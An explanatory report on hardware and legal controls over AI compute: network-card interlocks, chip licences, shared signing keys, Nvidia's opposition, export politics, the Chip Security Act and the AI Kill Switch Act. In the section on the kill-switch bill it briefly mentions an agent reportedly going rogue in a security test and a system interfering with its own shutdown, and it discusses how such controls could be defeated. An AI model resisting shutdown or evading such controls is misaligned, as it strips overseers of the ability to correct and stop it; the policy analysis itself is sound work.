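### An interlock, a speed limit and a licence

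The 2025 report by Petrie and Aarne describes the main parts of a combined design. An interlock in the network card blocks forbidden traffic, the guarantee processor requires a periodic licence, and an enclosure protects the hardware. They also discuss a minimal set of rules that nobody could revoke, under which the chip would keep running at reduced speed. The table shows how the three controls would affect different kinds of forbidden work.

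| What the operator wants to do | Block at the network card | Half-power limit | Expired licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train across many racks | Stops it | Slows it | Stops it |
| Generate text within one rack | Little effect | Little effect | Stops it |
| Copy out a model's weights | Stops it | Little effect | Stops it only once the licence has run out |

Only large training runs face two controls that could each stop them. Text generation would also face a second obstacle if every accelerator had an interlock covering its links to the host and to the rest of the rack. This interlock would be harder to build than a replacement network card, but without it, only the licence could prevent misuse inside a rack.

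The speed limit adds little security and is more useful as a mild response while the authority investigates.

The irrevocable minimum protects operators from an authority that wants to shut everything down, but it weakens the licence because an operator can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could repair a security flaw in the minimal rules without the operator's cooperation. The 2024 version, which would limit only the size of a cluster, seems the better compromise because it restrains large training runs but does not restrict small users.

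Separating the licence from the interlock would be the biggest improvement. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor enforces both, so one flaw in its firmware could defeat both. Designers could instead build the licence check into the accelerator's own circuits, as in Petrie's embedded off-switch, and give it a different signing key. If this reduced the shared risk from 5% to 1%, the chance of defeating both controls would fall from about 6% to 2%.

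That version would seriously hinder a company cheating in secret, because the company would have to find two unrelated weaknesses without alerting inspectors. A state that had learned to open the enclosures without triggering the tamper response could remove the interlock and any speed limit on the board. It would then only have to defeat the licence circuits inside the accelerator, which nobody has built yet.

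## Who would hold the switch, and has anyone agreed to it?

All of these designs give somebody outside the data centre power over the operator's chips. Researchers have proposed ways to divide and limit that power, but most have not been implemented. No chipmaker appears to have agreed to build a control that could stop its customers' accelerators, and the two American bills closest to the idea would require something else.

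### How many parties must agree

A government that held the switch alone could use it against a company that had criticised it, or against an ally in a trade dispute. The flexHEG designers would therefore share the keys among several parties and have the guarantee processor accept new rules only if a minimum number of them had signed. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, similarly protects the master key for the domain name system. It keeps the key in secure hardware that its staff can use only when at least three of seven outside key holders take part. Nobody has yet built such a scheme into an accelerator.

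Sharing the keys is more complicated for licences than for rules. If a chip needs signatures from k of n parties to keep running, any n − k + 1 of them can stop it by refusing to sign. Suppose each of five parties independently has a 10% chance of approving something it should refuse, and a 10% chance of refusing something it should approve.

| Signatures needed (k) | Refusals that stop the chip | Chance of a wrongful permission | Chance of a wrongful stop |
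|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

A high k prevents wrongful permissions, but it lets one or two governments shut down everybody's chips by refusing to renew a licence. Disagreement over a rule change is less dangerous, because the chips can keep running under the old rules. It would therefore make sense to require near-unanimity for a new rule and a simple majority for renewing a licence. This assumes that the parties make their mistakes independently, which five agencies of the same government would not.

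FlexHEG's irrevocable minimum set of rules, which also exists only as a design, would limit the harm if the parties could not agree. A government that blocked every renewal could only reduce the chips to this minimum, which the buyer would have known from the start.

### A target for saboteurs

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected the idea of building kill switches into GPUs. The company's main objection is that a switch would create a single point of failure, and it also argues that one would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its GPUs run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centres.

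The damage a thief or saboteur could do depends on the type of switch. If chips obeyed a remote "off" signal, a thief who stole the signing key could stop all of them at once. If chips instead needed current licences to run, the thief could only issue more licences. To cause a shutdown, a saboteur would have to block new licences by destroying the key or disabling the authority's servers, and operators would have until their existing licences expired to get the service restored. Petrie's backup keys in several countries are meant for this situation. Secure hardware for storing keys is already on the market, but no authority exists to run such a system.

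Rule updates are more dangerous. Anyone who obtained k keys could sign a rule that blocked all work, and it would look like an ordinary update. Operators could reduce the damage by testing each update on a few machines first, if the installation deadline left them enough time.

Operators already depend somewhat on a single key, because current chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. But those chips would keep working if Nvidia's servers disappeared, and licensed chips would not. Nvidia's objection is therefore a good argument against a licence that one authority issues from one key, but a weaker one against a system with several key holders and a fallback.

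Nvidia also compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. Officials could use stored keys to read private messages encrypted with it. The comparison only partly fits. A licensing key cannot decrypt anything, and Clipper's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while shutting out the government. That flaw is more a reason to doubt that a control will hold against the hardware's owner than a reason to fear hackers. But Clipper also made customers distrust products that contained it, and a chip with a government switch could easily have the same problem.

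### Whether the chip reports to anyone

A guarantee processor has access to everything that enters and leaves the accelerator, including customers' data and the weights of unreleased models. Buyers will want to know who else can see this information. To address this concern, the FlexHEG proposal calls for a processor with an open design that applies its rules locally, so that it never has to report to an outside party.

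OpenTitan, a project that Google helped to start, has taken a security chip with an open design into production, but that chip is far simpler than a processor that checks AI workloads. And a published design reassures buyers only if the chips they receive match it, which can be checked only by taking some of them apart.

Privacy also depends on who approves the connections between chips. If a central authority approves them, it learns the layout of every cluster. A local table of approved partners reveals nothing to the authority, but it also leaves the authority much less able to intervene.

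### Selling chips abroad

The mere suspicion of a switch has already caused trouble for Nvidia in China. The company designed its H20 chip for Chinese data centres to comply with American export rules. In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington lifted its restrictions on the chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether it contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* adds that the agency demanded related documents. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed and repeated the denial in a blog post.

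A chip that openly contained an American switch would presumably be harder still to sell in China, and buyers elsewhere might object too. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but warns that a government mandate would make American AI technology look controlled by Washington. Buyers may therefore object to a legally required mechanism that they would accept as a product feature.

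Supporters answer that buyers who accept the control should get something in return. RAND's 2024 working paper looked for mechanisms that could justify exempting chips from export controls, and Petrie has proposed the same exchange. A foreign buyer would then choose between a powerful chip with a switch and a weaker chip without one, instead of between two equally powerful chips.

The US government already decides case by case whether Nvidia may sell the H200 in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Officials could in principle make an enforceable usage limit a condition of approval. But Congress is moving towards a flat ban on newer chips through the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026). While the ban lasted, adding a switch would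 not allow Nvidia to sell those chips there.

The exchange looks more promising for countries that the United States neither fully trusts nor wants to cut off. Their governments could also hold some of the keys. If the United States, the buyer's government and a third country each held one, and a licence needed signatures from two of the three, the United States could not stop the chips by itself, and the buyer would need one other signature to keep them running.

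### Who supports it

Most of the support comes from research groups, none of which makes accelerators, and they want different things. CNAS and RAND were mainly interested in American export controls. The flexHEG group wanted rules that several countries would agree on, and has since become more cautious about enforcing them.

The chip industry opposes even milder requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), its American trade body, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill about locating exported chips. It objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms and warned that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. Industry groups would prefer that the government's standards institute, NIST, test the technology before Congress requires it.

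Nvidia, the association's largest member, may not agree that the tracking measures are "infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is one politician's recollection of a private conversation. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, however, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

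None of this shows that Nvidia could build a secure way to stop a chip. It is still fair to call the embedded off-switch and flexHEG untested, and NIST's involvement would be useful for both.

### A bill about location

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the bill as a way to keep advanced chips from being smuggled to foreign adversaries. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

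*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion of the chip. Regular audits at the customer's site would count, so the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The strictest option that Newsroom America lists is for the GPU to signal its location when it comes online. The department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which is the kind of reporting home that flexHEG's designers wanted to avoid.

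None of the provisions Rehman quotes requires a chip to slow down or stop if the check fails. Another rule would require reports to the Commerce Department when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or there are signs of tampering. The quoted definition covers any security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, without mentioning or excluding one that disables the chip.

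The bill's second stage could introduce a stronger control. The department would have up to two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and up to two more to require any that it found appropriate. The May 2025 version allowed one year for the assessment and required the department to impose suitable mechanisms ("shall"), while the later version only permits it to do so ("may").

Congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing had already denounced this plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on 3 December 2026, according to Faisal, who expected the combined text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of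 becoming law, but it had not done so as of 6 December.

Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to go further in the new year with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip can connect. This would come much closer to the controls that RAND and Petrie describe. Whether the bill would enforce anything depends on what an unlicensed chip could still do offline.

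### A bill about shutdown

The other bill deals directly with throttling and shutdown, but it regulates AI companies rather than their chips. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced it on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had said that one of its agents went rogue during a security test (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market cloud prices. At an invented price of $4 an hour to rent a B200, $100 million would buy 25 million chip-hours. At the training speed Asad and Grunseid measured, those hours would provide about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly six times the EU's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys a larger training run, so the law would exempt increasingly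 capable models unless the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adjusted the definition in its annual updates.

The duties fall on companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. They could probably do all of this with ordinary software on their own servers, and the bill requires nothing from chipmakers. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a required ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", but the bill's text does not require the ability to throttle. It requires DHS only to consider adding that requirement, as part of a graduated response that could limit how fast a model answers or how much computing power it gets.

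DHS could order a company to act once it determined that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system interfering with its own shutdown. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need either to agree, so k, as defined above, is 1. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. If DHS does not respond within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

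This gives the operator much less protection from a mistaken or abusive order than flexHEG's shared keys would. But the government also has less power, because the company has to carry out the order itself. If it refuses, DHS can fine it up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the maximum fine would be ruinous. For a company earning $50 billion a year from its models, the maximum fine would be only about 15% of that daily revenue, and the company might decide to pay.

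The Kill Switch Act also would not cover some of the cases that hardware controls are meant for, such as a company that uses a powerful model only internally or a thief who runs stolen weights in secret. The law could work quickly against a cooperative company whose model had malfunctioned, which is the situation its sponsors had in mind.

### How long new hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne's estimates from 2025 add up to between 3.7 and 7.9 years for accelerators with new built-in circuits to replace the older ones. The table compares this with the faster options and the bills' deadlines, assuming that the work started, or the bills became law, on 6 December 2026.

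| Control | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown by the AI company itself | DHS issues its rule within 90 days | By March 2027 |
| Location checks on exported chips | Commerce requires them within a year | By December 2027 |
| Licences in existing firmware | The manufacturer writes an update and operators install it | About December 2027 |
| Bandwidth limits in added network equipment | Engineers develop the devices in under two years | Before December 2028, plus installation |
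| "Enhanced" mechanisms on exported chips | Commerce uses the full four years | December 2030 |
| New circuits in the accelerator | Manufacturers change their designs and older chips fall out of use | August 2030 to late 2034 |

The quicker options mostly suit operators willing to cooperate, because somebody has to install the firmware or network equipment at their sites. If Commerce took until December 2030 to require enhanced mechanisms, and the mechanisms needed new circuits, older chips might remain in use for frontier work until 2033 or 2034.

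Manufacturers could shorten the wait by building dormant circuits into their next designs before any government decides to use them. Intel has already put dormant circuits in its pay-to-unlock processors. But China has accused Nvidia of selling chips with a hidden or inactive off-switch, so a manufacturer would have to disclose the circuits and settle who holds the keys before shipping any chips.
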